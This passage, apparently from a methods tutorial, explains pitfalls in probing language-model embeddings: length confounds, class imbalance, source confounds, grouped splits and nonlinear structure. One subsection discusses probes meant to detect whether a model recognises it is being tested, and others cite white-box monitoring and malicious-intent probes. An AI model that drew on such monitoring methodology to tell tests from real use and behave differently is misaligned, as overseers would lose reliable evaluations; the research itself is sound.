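1. On the training set, compute the mean embedding x̄ and the mean length L̄.
2. Fit a regression that predicts each dimension of the embedding from the length. The slopes are b = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − L̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σᵢ (Lᵢ − L̄)², one for each dimension.
3. Replace every embedding x, in both the training and the test set, with x − x̄ − b(L − L̄).
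4. Train and test the probe on the new embeddings.

The regression must not use the test examples. Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that fitting it on all the data makes the training and test sets depend on each other, which can bias the score. The same applies to any other processing of the embeddings. Li and colleagues withdrew the results of a pilot study on 48 sentences, in which they had fitted whitening (a transformation that gives all directions equal variance) on the sentences they tested. In the pilot, a modern embedding model did far better than one from 2021. When they used 5,062 training sentences and fitted whitening only on those, the older model did slightly better.

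Residualising can expose a hidden length effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", in a language model's answers to competition maths problems. The count predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.807. Residualising on answer length lowered this to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

Pradhan and Goley (2026) applied a related method to embeddings in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a study of how language models weigh conflicting sources. They trained linear probes to distinguish messages that describe a suitable statistical method from messages with unsuitable jargon. The messages came from venture capital, marketing and public health. Probes trained on one of these domains and tested on another had a mean AUROC of 0.92 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

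The prompts with unsuitable jargon were shorter in every domain, by about 5 tokens in venture capital, 26 in marketing and 41 in public health. Ranking prompts by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.49, 0.85 and 0.94 in those domains, and 0.81 for all three together. The probes' 0.92 comes from training on one domain and testing on another, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.81. But because the length difference has the same direction in every domain, ranking by length should transfer between them. Its AUROC would then be roughly 0.76, the mean of the three separate figures, which is clearly lower than the probes' score.

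Pradhan and Goley then trained a regression to predict length from the embeddings and removed the direction of its weights. The mean AUROC between domains fell by 0.13 to 0.79, so the probes also used information outside that direction. That information may still be related to length, because removing the direction that best predicts length generally leaves other directions correlated with it. The removed direction may also have carried information about the method, so the drop doesn't measure length's contribution.

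Removing a confound can also raise a score. Regressing out the density of technical terms, with the regression fitted only on training data, raised the mean AUROC for another model, Qwen 32B, from 0.83 to 0.93. The relationship between density and category was reversed in one of the three domains, so density had probably been making the probe's predictions worse there.

### What residualising leaves behind and what it removes

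A linear regression removes only the straight-line relationship with length. For example, a coordinate that is 1 for sequences of more than 350 tokens and −1 for shorter ones depends only on length. In the worked example, residualising it would still leave about 15% of the difference between the category means, which a linear probe could use. For plain averages of identically distributed tokens, the expected slopes are zero, so residualising changes almost nothing and a nonlinear probe can still predict length from the norm. A more flexible regression also removes curved effects, but Chyzhyk and colleagues caution that it can overfit and remove real signal.

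Linear residualising can add information about the confound that a nonlinear classifier can use. Hamdan and colleagues tested the extreme case, using the label itself as the confound. On data about bank customers, a decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after residualising. It rose to 0.99 even when they first shuffled the features, which destroys any real link with the label. Residualising had shifted the values for the two categories by slightly different amounts, and the tree used this difference. Logistic regression lost accuracy, as it should when information about the label is removed. A linear probe is therefore safer after linear residualising, and anyone who uses a nonlinear one should repeat the test with shuffled embeddings.

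Residualising also removes real signal when length differs between categories. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for every sequence in the longer category of the worked example and −1 for every sequence in the shorter one. Within each category, the coordinate doesn't depend on length. But the categories account for half of the variance in length, so regressing the coordinate on length gives a slope of 0.01 per token. Subtracting the predicted part halves the distance between the category means and adds variation from the lengths within each category. The coordinate's accuracy in identifying the category falls from 100% to 84%. More of the signal disappears as the link between length and category gets stronger, and all of it disappears when category fully determines length.

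One way to avoid this loss is to regress the training embeddings on length and category together and subtract only the length term. This would leave the coordinate in the example unchanged, but it assumes that length has the same effect on the embeddings in both categories.

Sometimes the category itself affects length. Harder maths problems tend to produce longer answers, so removing answer length from an embedding also removes part of what distinguishes hard problems from easy ones. If the probe scores lower after residualising, its signal overlaps with length, but the embeddings may still encode difficulty.

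## How does class imbalance affect the plot and the probe?

A dataset is imbalanced if some categories have many more examples than others. Researchers often choose these proportions when they assemble a probing dataset. Changing them can alter a PCA plot and several measures of a probe's success, even though the model stays the same.

### Class proportions in a PCA plot

Suppose a share p of the examples belongs to class A and the rest to class B, with the class means a distance D apart. Put B's mean at 0 and A's at D. The overall mean is pD, so the variance of the class means is

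p(D − pD)² + (1 − p)(pD)² = p(1 − p)D².

The difference between the class means adds variance to the embeddings, on top of the variance within each class. This added variance is largest when the classes are equal in size and approaches zero as one of them becomes rarer.

For example, suppose D is 6, the variance within each class is 1, and a second axis, unrelated to the classes, has a variance of 5. With equal classes, the class axis has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and becomes the first component. If A makes up 5% of the examples, the class axis has a variance of about 2.7, and the unrelated axis becomes the first component. The switch happens when A's share falls below about 13%. Each example has the same embedding in both cases, and a linear classifier could separate the classes almost perfectly. But if there were two unrelated axes of variance 5, a plot of the first two components would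 not show the rare class as a separate group. *Maximum Margin Principal Components* (Luo and Durrant, 2017) derives the same term and gives it as the reason PCA works poorly for classification when classes are imbalanced.

*Principal components analysis and the reported low intrinsic dimensionality of gene expression* (Lenz, Müller and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates the effect of class imbalance on PCA, using measurements of gene activity. Of the 7,100 samples, 275 (3.9%) came from liver tissue or liver cancer, and the fourth component separated these from the rest. In an earlier dataset with only 1.2% liver samples, the fourth component had tracked measurement quality instead. When the researchers kept only 70–80% of their own liver samples, the fourth component separated liver and muscle together from the rest. With 60% or fewer, it had no clear biological meaning.

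A category can be missing from the leading components even when it is common. Among 208 lymphoma samples, 90 from women and 118 from men, the first four components did not separate the sexes, because few genes differ between women and men. Most of the information about sex was in components 20 to 33.

A probe trained only on leading components can also miss a rare category. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) points out that components fitted to all the data reproduce a group less accurately if its pattern of variation differs from the majority's.

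To check whether class proportions are responsible for the pattern in a plot, a researcher can draw equal numbers from each class, or give each class the same total weight in the mean and covariance matrix. *Uncertainty-Aware Principal Component Analysis* (2019) discusses such weights for recordings of four frog families, with 4,420, 2,165, 542 and 68 calls. Equal weighting can overemphasise small groups, since one call from the smallest family then counts as much as 65 from the largest. A balanced plot can show that a category would account for much of the variance if its classes were equally common, but not that the category dominates the original data.

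Balancing the classes does not guarantee a faithful PCA plot. *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* explains how uneven sampling distorts plots of human populations, but *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* argues that evenly sampled populations can also produce misleading plots if they contribute unevenly to the covariance matrix.

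### Centring can remove part of a category

Some unsupervised probes subtract a separate mean from each of two groups, which causes a different problem. Contrast-consistent search, for example, looks for a direction in a language model's embeddings that separates true statements from false ones. It adds "Yes" and "No" to each question and embeds both versions. It then subtracts the mean "Yes" embedding from each "Yes" embedding and the mean "No" embedding from each "No" embedding, which removes the difference between the two words.

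Suppose true statements lie at 1 and false ones at −1 along some direction, and "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions. The "Yes" versions then have a mean of 0.8 and the "No" versions a mean of −0.8. For the questions where "Yes" is correct, subtracting these means moves the true version to 0.2 and the false one to −0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.4. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* found that performance fell considerably starting at an 80/20 split on one dataset and a 90/10 split on another.

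### Accuracy, recall and precision

A majority baseline always predicts the most common class, so its accuracy is that class's share of the test set. This accuracy shows how far imbalance alone can raise a score. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) includes this baseline for every protein task in its evaluation.

Other measures treat the classes separately. A class's recall is the share of its examples that the probe identifies, and its precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recalls, so a probe that always predicts the same class scores 1/K when there are K classes. A macro average, such as macro-F1, also gives every class equal weight.

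Overall accuracy can hide failure on rare classes. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tested three models of gene activity on three datasets. In one dataset, the largest class was 2,822 times the size of the smallest. For all nine pairs of model and dataset, accuracy was higher than macro-F1, which was higher than recall on the rare classes.

A majority baseline can score well on balanced accuracy. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), which predicts yes-or-no features of the world's languages, reports a majority baseline of 0.751. A single constant answer would score 0.5, so this baseline presumably uses the most common answer for each feature. When class proportions differ between known groups of examples, a baseline that uses each group's most common answer is harder to beat than a constant answer.

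Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of examples that are positive. The table shows a probe that detects 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90% | 8% |

At 1% prevalence, 10,000 examples include 100 positives, of which the probe finds 90. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 negatives, so its precision is 90/1,080, or about 8%. Precision is this low because negatives are 99 times as common as positives, while the probe is only nine times as likely to flag a positive as a negative. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes the same problem in language identification, where a classifier can label a text English even if it fits a rare language a hundred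 times better.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence, because it compares one random positive with one random negative. This makes it better than precision for testing whether embeddings encode a rare category. Precision matters if someone wants to use the probe as a detector. AUROC averages over all cut-offs, so it is useful to also report performance at one practical cut-off. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also reports recall at a false-positive rate of 10%, which doesn't depend on prevalence either.

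### Class weights, resampling and cut-offs

A probe's scores can carry a lot of information about a rare class even when its accuracy barely beats the majority baseline. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, the class means are 2 apart, and 5% of examples are positive. The most accurate cut-off is then above the mean of the positives, so the probe misses most of them. Weighting each positive 19 times as heavily in training gives the classes equal total weight and moves the cut-off to the midpoint between the two means.

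| Training | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 96% | 32% | 71% | 66% | 0.92 |
| Weighted | 84% | 84% | 22% | 84% | 0.92 |

A baseline that always predicts the majority class is 95% accurate, so the unweighted probe looks almost useless when judged by accuracy. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that accuracy can underestimate the information in embeddings in this way, and uses AUROC as its main measure.

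In this example, class weighting only adds ln 19, or about 2.9, to the probe's constant b. Moving the unweighted probe's cut-off would have the same effect, provided the researcher chooses it on validation data. With limited data and regularisation, weighting can also change the probe's direction, for better or worse. Weighting distorts the predicted probabilities too. At the midpoint, the weighted probe predicts a probability of 50%, although only 5% of examples there are positive.

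In *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings*, Guerrero-Viu, López-Cifuentes and colleagues (2026) measured how class weighting affects maps made from satellite embeddings. They used a nonlinear network as the classifier and weighted each class in proportion to the inverse square root of its frequency. On land cover, weighting raised balanced accuracy from 48.8% to 55.7% with no loss of accuracy. On crop types, it raised balanced accuracy from 69.9% to 76.3% but lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 79.9%.

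Resampling has similar effects. Repeating examples from rare classes is equivalent to weighting them, but the researcher must split the data first, or copies of an example can end up in both the training and test sets. Discarding examples from common classes wastes data. Balancing the test set also makes precision on the rare classes look higher than it would be at their natural prevalence.

None of these methods adds information about the rare class. If a dataset has 17 examples of it, they may not cover much of its variety, however heavily the probe weights them.

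### The BERT narrative study by class

In the study of *Pride and Prejudice*, 3,570 of the 5,088 tokens are "others" and only 25 are "causality". Bei and colleagues set aside 1,527 tokens for testing and gave each class the weight N/(K·N_c), where N is the number of training examples, K the number of classes and N_c the number of training examples in class c. A "causality" token therefore had a weight of 41.89 and an "others" token 0.28.

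| Class | All tokens | Test tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others | 3,570 | 1,071 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Character | 1,177 | 353 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Time | 179 | 54 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Space | 137 | 41 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Causality | 25 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The accuracy of 94% mostly reflects the two large classes. If the probe had missed every causality token, its accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.4 percentage points. The mean recall of 0.83 is more informative, since a probe that always answered "others" would score 0.20.

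The probe misclassified only 4% of the "others" tokens, but that is about 43 tokens, more than all 41 space tokens in the test set. These errors account for most of the false positives in the four narrative classes and help explain the low precision for space and causality. The probe also labelled 19% of time, 29% of space and 25% of causality tokens as "others".

Class weighting also helps explain why the control probe on random vectors was less accurate than the majority baseline. The weights penalized always predicting "others", and the random vectors contained no useful information for telling the classes apart. Macro-F1 gives a fairer comparison than accuracy, and the control probe scored 0.20 against 0.78 for the probe on BERT.

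A stronger baseline would predict the narrative class from part of speech alone. Pronouns make up 60% of the character tokens, partly because the annotation rules tied the classes to kinds of words. Bei and colleagues leave this baseline to future work, so their results show that the labels are linearly decodable but don't show that BERT represents narrative beyond parts of speech.

The paper's PCA plot leaves out the "others" category, so it cannot show whether narrative tokens separate from the rest. The first two components explained 13.7% of the variance. The paper takes this as a sign that a linear projection cannot separate the categories, but a low share of variance does not show that.

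### Uncertainty for rare classes

The probe found six of the eight causality tokens. The simplest 95% interval for a proportion, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would run from 45% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed recall, n the number of test examples in the class and z is 1.96. For causality it gives 41–93%, and for character about 95–98%. Even if the probe had found all eight causality tokens, the lower limit would be only 68%.

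This uncertainty also affects macro averages. One more missed causality token would lower mean recall by 2.5 percentage points but accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Random splits can leave a rare class out of the test set. Stratified splits, which Bei and colleagues used, keep the class proportions the same in each part. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) uses them in cross-validation, which rotates the test set so that every example is tested once. Cross-validation would give 25 causality tokens to score instead of eight. If the probe found 19 of them, the interval would narrow to roughly 57–89%.

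These intervals assume independent examples. The 25 causality tokens include only seven different words, and 11 of the tokens are "for", so the real uncertainty is greater. Labelling errors also matter more in a rare class. Bei and colleagues found that "for" was labelled causality in one phrase and "others" in a grammatically parallel one.

### Probes at 19 class ratios

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different kind of probe, trained on the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, copes better with imbalance. They hoped it would need fewer examples of the rare class. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets and embeddings from the language model Gemma-2-9B, and varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, with the same share in the training and test sets.

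For each dataset and ratio, they selected the probe with the best validation AUROC from five standard methods, including logistic regression, and measured its AUROC on the test set. They then repeated the selection with sparse autoencoder probes added. The added probes did not meaningfully improve test AUROC at any ratio, and the result was similar on Llama-3.1-8B. The sparse autoencoder probes were selected more often at extreme ratios, but this did not improve test scores. Validation scores are noisy when the rare class has few examples, so adding more probes increases the chance of selecting one that scored well by luck.

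### Imbalance in the model's training data

A researcher can rebalance the probing data without changing the embeddings, but imbalance in the model's training data can affect them. Protein language models, for instance, are trained on far more cellular than viral proteins. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) studies supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to place examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart. On seven two-class sets of natural and medical images, the paper found that the method performed worse as the imbalance increased.

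Balancing the probing set removes the direct effect of class proportions on the plot and the score, but not the effects of the model's training. If the probe still scores poorly on a category that was rare in the training data, the model may have seen too few examples of it, or the category may be harder to represent. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical models on different class proportions and probe them all with the same balanced set.

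## Is the probe detecting the category or the source of the data?

Researchers often take each category from a different dataset, so a probe can separate the categories by differences in the datasets' format, vocabulary or topic. The problem is worst when each dataset contains only one category, because anything that identifies the dataset then identifies the category too. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets to train probes that distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. Eleven of the datasets contained only one of the two categories, and a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its embedding with 89% accuracy.

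### A probe for three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether a language model represents different kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelled each question by its benchmark.

| Label | Benchmark | Questions | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic problems about a passage | 4 |
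| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | School science | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI | Which hypothesis better explains two observations | 2 |

They gave the questions to Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, and trained a linear probe at each layer on the embedding of the prompt's last token. Accuracy was near chance in the earliest layers, as expected, since every prompt ended with the same words. It reached 100% at layer 32. A probe for the benchmark was necessarily 100% accurate too, because each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so both labels group the questions identically.

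The researchers then residualised the layer-32 embeddings on the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that the separation came entirely from the format of the tasks.

They supported this with two other tests. The first compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The closest description matched the label in 42.5% of cases, which they took as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But with 750 solutions, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the solutions do differ somewhat, in reasoning or only in topic. The second test was steering, which adds a direction to the embeddings while the model answers. Directions between the category means corrected 40.0% of previously wrong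 answers, and random directions corrected 31.7% (p = 0.286). This test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

The study also reports that a classifier given only the number of answer options was 33.3% accurate, but a classifier can reach 66.7% with that information. Answering "abductive" whenever there are two options gets 250 questions right, and answering "deductive" whenever there are four gets another 250 right, or 500 out of 750 in total. A classifier would score 33.3% if its input were the same for every question, so the reported figure may come from a coding error.

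### Why accuracy had to fall to chance

If a regression of the embeddings includes an indicator for each source, its residuals average zero within every source, whatever other inputs it includes. In this study each category has its own source, so replacing the embeddings with their residuals gives all three categories the same mean.

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, shows what this does to a linear probe. Let r be the residualised embedding, c the category and L a loss that is convex in the probe's scores Wr + b, as the loss of logistic regression is. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a category is at least as high as the loss at the category's average score, so

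E[L(Wr + b, c)] ≥ E[L(W·E[r | c] + b, c)].

If every category has the same mean m, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every example the same scores, Wm + b. So no linear probe can have a lower loss than the best constant probe. For three equally common categories, the best constant probe gives each category a probability of one third.

Accuracy would therefore have fallen to about a third whether or not Qwen3-14B represents kinds of reasoning. If one coordinate of the embedding were 1 for every deductive question and 0 for all the others, residualising would make it 0 for every question. The same procedure would reduce a noun–verb probe to chance if the nouns came from one file and the verbs from another. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about checking whether an erasure method has worked. A linear probe is at chance by construction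 on the data used to fit the eraser, so its score there is no evidence about new data.

The match with one third need not be exact. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so leaves a little of the difference between the means. In cross-validation, the means also differ slightly within each training set. The theorem applies to probes that minimise a convex loss, and other linear rules can still beat chance. Suppose a coordinate is −1 for two thirds of category A and 2 for the rest, and 1 for two thirds of category B and −2 for the rest. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gives the coordinate no weight, but a cut-off at zero classifies 67% of the examples correctly. Nonlinear probes can also use differences between distributions with equal means.

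Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that residualising on source may remove genuine signal, and suggest residualising only on option count and response length in future work. This wouldn't settle the question either, because the probe was still almost perfectly accurate when they restricted the data to the two benchmarks with four options. Something other than option count therefore separates those benchmarks, but it could be topic, wording or reasoning. The study's title overstates the result because, with one source per label, the data cannot show whether the probe detects format or reasoning.

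### Matching formats

One way to separate category from format is to collect every combination of the two. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this for probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test of the model or an ordinary request. The usual training data are benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. The study adds chat messages that another language model rewrote as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

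| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational tests | Chat messages | Rewritten chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the benchmark format. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal, academic style without changing their structure barely affected it, so it was responding to layout rather than tone.

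The second probe looks much better, but its design does not fully rule out the source of the data as an explanation. Both kinds of chat message came from ShareGPT, and all the tests came from elsewhere. The probe may be detecting the topics of ShareGPT messages, which can stay the same when a message is rewritten. Its success shows that the embeddings contain something that distinguishes the two groups in both formats, but that something may not be the purpose of the prompt.

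Matched pairs of texts give tighter control over topic. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trains a probe for toxicity on toxic sentences and polite rewrites of them, and argues that the probe therefore cannot rely on topical keywords. The probe could still rely on the insults that the rewriting removed, because matching controls only for the properties that the paired texts share.

### Several sources per category

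If every source contains examples of both categories, the researcher can calculate how much source alone could explain. Suppose there are two sources, and the first supplies a share π_A of category A and π_B of category B. Ranking examples by source alone gives an AUROC of

½ + |π_A − π_B| / 2.

He and colleagues derived this formula for a privacy problem, in which a patient's diagnosis reveals other facts about the patient. If one source supplies 90% of the examples in one category and 30% in the other, a classifier that knows only the source reaches an AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC is 0.5, or chance, when the shares are equal, and 1.0 when each category comes from its own source. A held-out AUROC clearly above this figure shows that the embeddings carry information about the category beyond the source.

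A lower AUROC does not rule such information out, so it is better to compare categories within each source. This means computing the AUROC separately for each source and averaging the results, weighting each source by its number of positive–negative pairs. For example, He and colleagues used *LEACE*'s method to erase from chest X-ray embeddings whether a patient had a chest tube, which was strongly associated with the diagnosis. A probe for the tube then did worse overall than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

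If most sources contain only one category, the researcher can't compare categories within those sources, but can hold out each source in turn for testing. Fomin compared this with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was held out. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. Several standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources did not close the gap.

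The 0.912 is the better estimate of how the probe would do on a new source. The gap may reflect more than dataset shortcuts, because a held-out dataset can contain a kind of malicious prompt that no other dataset covers. The test is impossible when each category has only one source. Without LogiQA, for example, Sahoo and colleagues would have had no deductive questions to train on.

### Training on one source and testing on another

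Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave an early example of a stricter test in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote several sets of simple statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and gave each set its own topic and template. Every set contained both true and false statements, so a probe couldn't tell whether a statement was true just by recognising its set. They trained probes on one set and tested them on others. On the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

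Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how accurate a classifier could be from the text alone, using short sequences of characters and words. Within the sets of number comparisons, it was 97–99% accurate. "x is larger than y" is true when x − y is positive, so a linear classifier only needs to give each number a weight that depends on its position in the sentence. High probe accuracy within those sets is therefore weak evidence about the model. When Garg trained the text classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on the Spanish statements, it was 49% accurate, while the published probes reached 97%, so the wording of the comparisons can't explain the probes' transfer to Spanish.

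A probe that works on a second dataset may still be detecting a feature other than truth that both datasets share, such as how probable the text is. For statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and LLaMA-2-70B's log probability was 0.95. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes to separate likely from unlikely text that made no factual claims. Those probes did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tend to be improbable. For negated statements about cities, that correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false.

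Negation can also reveal that a probe has learned the wrong feature. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the negated versions. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on statements without negation. But in layers 4–10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They had probably learned whether the two things in a statement go together, as Paris and France do. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers also worked on negated statements.

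Transfer can also depend on the training set. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on five types of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth, transferred well to one another, but a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five types. A single probe trained on all the datasets worked on every one. The paper concludes that general truth directions exist. This may be right, but a linear probe can also combine a separate cue for each dataset, so testing on a dataset the probe has not seen is again the stronger test.

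Even if a probe transfers from one source to another, this rules out only confounds that differ between the sources. In Pradhan and Goley's study, for example, a probe that detected only length would have transferred between all three subject areas.

### Classifiers that see only the surface

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets out controls for testing whether embeddings reveal that a model saw particular benchmark questions in training. The probe has to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. Braun requires the two sets to be exchangeable, meaning that if the model had seen neither, someone with only the text could do no better than chance at telling them apart. Randomly choosing which questions go into the training data guarantees this. A newly written set that matches the original, or a held-out part of the same corpus, may come close, but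 sets from different websites or periods generally do not.

To check the requirement, Braun trains a surface classifier that has no access to the model's layers beyond the token embeddings. Its inputs are

- the average of the token embeddings;
- counts of short character sequences;
- simple statistics such as length and the share of digits;
- the probability of the text according to a separate language model.

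The surface classifier had a balanced accuracy of about 0.856 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia texts from before and after a cut-off date. A probe that separates those texts is therefore not evidence that the model remembers any of them. On training and held-out texts from two parts of the Pile, a large public corpus, the surface classifier was at chance (0.49–0.52).

The obvious next step is to subtract the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's, but Braun found the difference unreliable. In simulations without any memorised questions, increasing the surface classifier's inputs from 96 numbers to 1,200 lowered its own accuracy from 0.65 to 0.57, because it had more weights to learn from the same number of examples. The probe then appeared to have an advantage, and the rate of false positives rose from 3% to 99%. Braun's solution is to compare layers, using weights w_ℓ that sum to zero.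 If A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ and S is the surface classifier's, then

Σ w_ℓ(A_ℓ − S) = Σ w_ℓ A_ℓ,

so S cancels out. However, surface differences may be easier to decode at some layers than at others, and this has to be estimated and subtracted as well. On a model that had been deliberately trained on benchmark questions, one test gave p = 0.0075, but including the uncertainty of that estimate raised it to 0.0745.

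Braun's requirement that the surface classifier fail needs adjusting for most categories. It suits a category such as whether a model has seen a question, which depends on the model's training, so the text need not reveal it. But whether a question calls for deduction depends on the text itself, and the requirement would rule out every category of that kind. For those categories, the sets should match in everything except the category, and the surface classifier provides a baseline for the probe. It should be tuned as carefully as the probe, because a poorly trained one makes the probe look better than it is.

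This baseline can change how we interpret published results. Garg compared text classifiers with probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's embeddings. The text classifiers were almost as accurate (92–98%) as the probes (94–98%), probably because the conversations were written to reveal these attributes. Another check is to remove cues from the text. In the 2026 workshop paper *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10.

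### Related items on both sides of a split

A probe can also exploit links between individual training and test items, as in the earlier example of a word such as "make" that occurs in both texts. Sentences from the same template, photographs of the same person and questions about the same passage create the same problem when they are split between the training and test sets.

In biology, this problem arises with homologous proteins, which descend from a common ancestor and often have similar sequences. A database may contain hundreds of nearly identical versions of one viral protein. Even an untrained network gives similar sequences similar embeddings, so a probe trained on some of these versions can label the rest without having learned anything general about viral proteins.

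Suppose a dataset has two equally common categories and consists of pairs of near-copies with the same label, and the embeddings contain no information about the category except which pair an item belongs to. If a random 80% of the items are in the training set, about 80% of test items have their partner there. A probe that gives each of these items its partner's label gets them right, and it gets half of the rest right by chance, so its accuracy is about 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. With groups of ten near-copies, almost every test item has a near-copy in the training set, and accuracy approaches 100%.

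The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps related items together.

1. Give every item a group, such as its word, template, patient or protein family.
2. Assign whole groups at random to the training, validation and test sets.
3. In cross-validation, keep each group within one fold.
4. Calculate uncertainty by resampling groups, because 1,000 proteins from 20 families contain much less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated ones.

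In the near-copy example, a grouped split would lower accuracy to 50%, the correct result. He and colleagues split their portraits by person and their X-rays by patient. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses different templates in the training and test sets.

For proteins, the researcher clusters the sequences by similarity and assigns each whole cluster to either the training set or the test set. Grouping only sequences that are at least 90% identical keeps near-copies together, but more distant relatives can still end up in both sets. A lower threshold makes the test harder, and reporting scores at several thresholds shows how much the probe depends on close relatives.

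Items can be related in several ways, even across datasets. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements about cities use the same cities and countries as the originals. If a probe trained on the originals has learned to associate Paris with France, it will misclassify the negated statement even if the model represents truth correctly. Splitting by city across both sets prevents this. Similarly, a chat message and its rewritten version belong in the same group. Fomin found two datasets with identical system prompts and merged them before holding either out.

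Grouped splits do not remove source confounds. If all the viral proteins come from one database and all the cellular ones from another, a probe can learn to distinguish the databases on the training families and apply the same distinction to the held-out families. Testing for this requires viral and cellular proteins from the same database, or from a second pair of databases that the probe has not seen.

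## What does a failed probe show?

When a linear probe scores at chance on held-out examples, the embeddings may still encode the category. The categories may be arranged so that no flat boundary separates them, or the researcher may have missed the information by choosing the wrong layer, averaging it away or training the probe badly.

### Categories that no flat boundary can separate

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. An example belongs to the category if a and b differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. The coordinates determine the category completely, but no linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly. A linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c and places an example in the category if the score is positive. The scores of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) should both be positive, and they add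 up to 2c. The scores of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) should both be negative, but they also add up to 2c, so c would have to be both positive and negative. Logistic regression gives both coordinates a weight of zero, because examples inside and outside the category have the same mean.

A probe with two hidden units can solve this. One unit computes max(0, a + b) and the other computes max(0, −a − b). Their sum is 2 when a and b are equal and 0 when they differ, so a cut-off of 1 separates the two cases. Leung's negated adjectives had the same structure, which is why a linear probe on averaged token embeddings was only 50% accurate.

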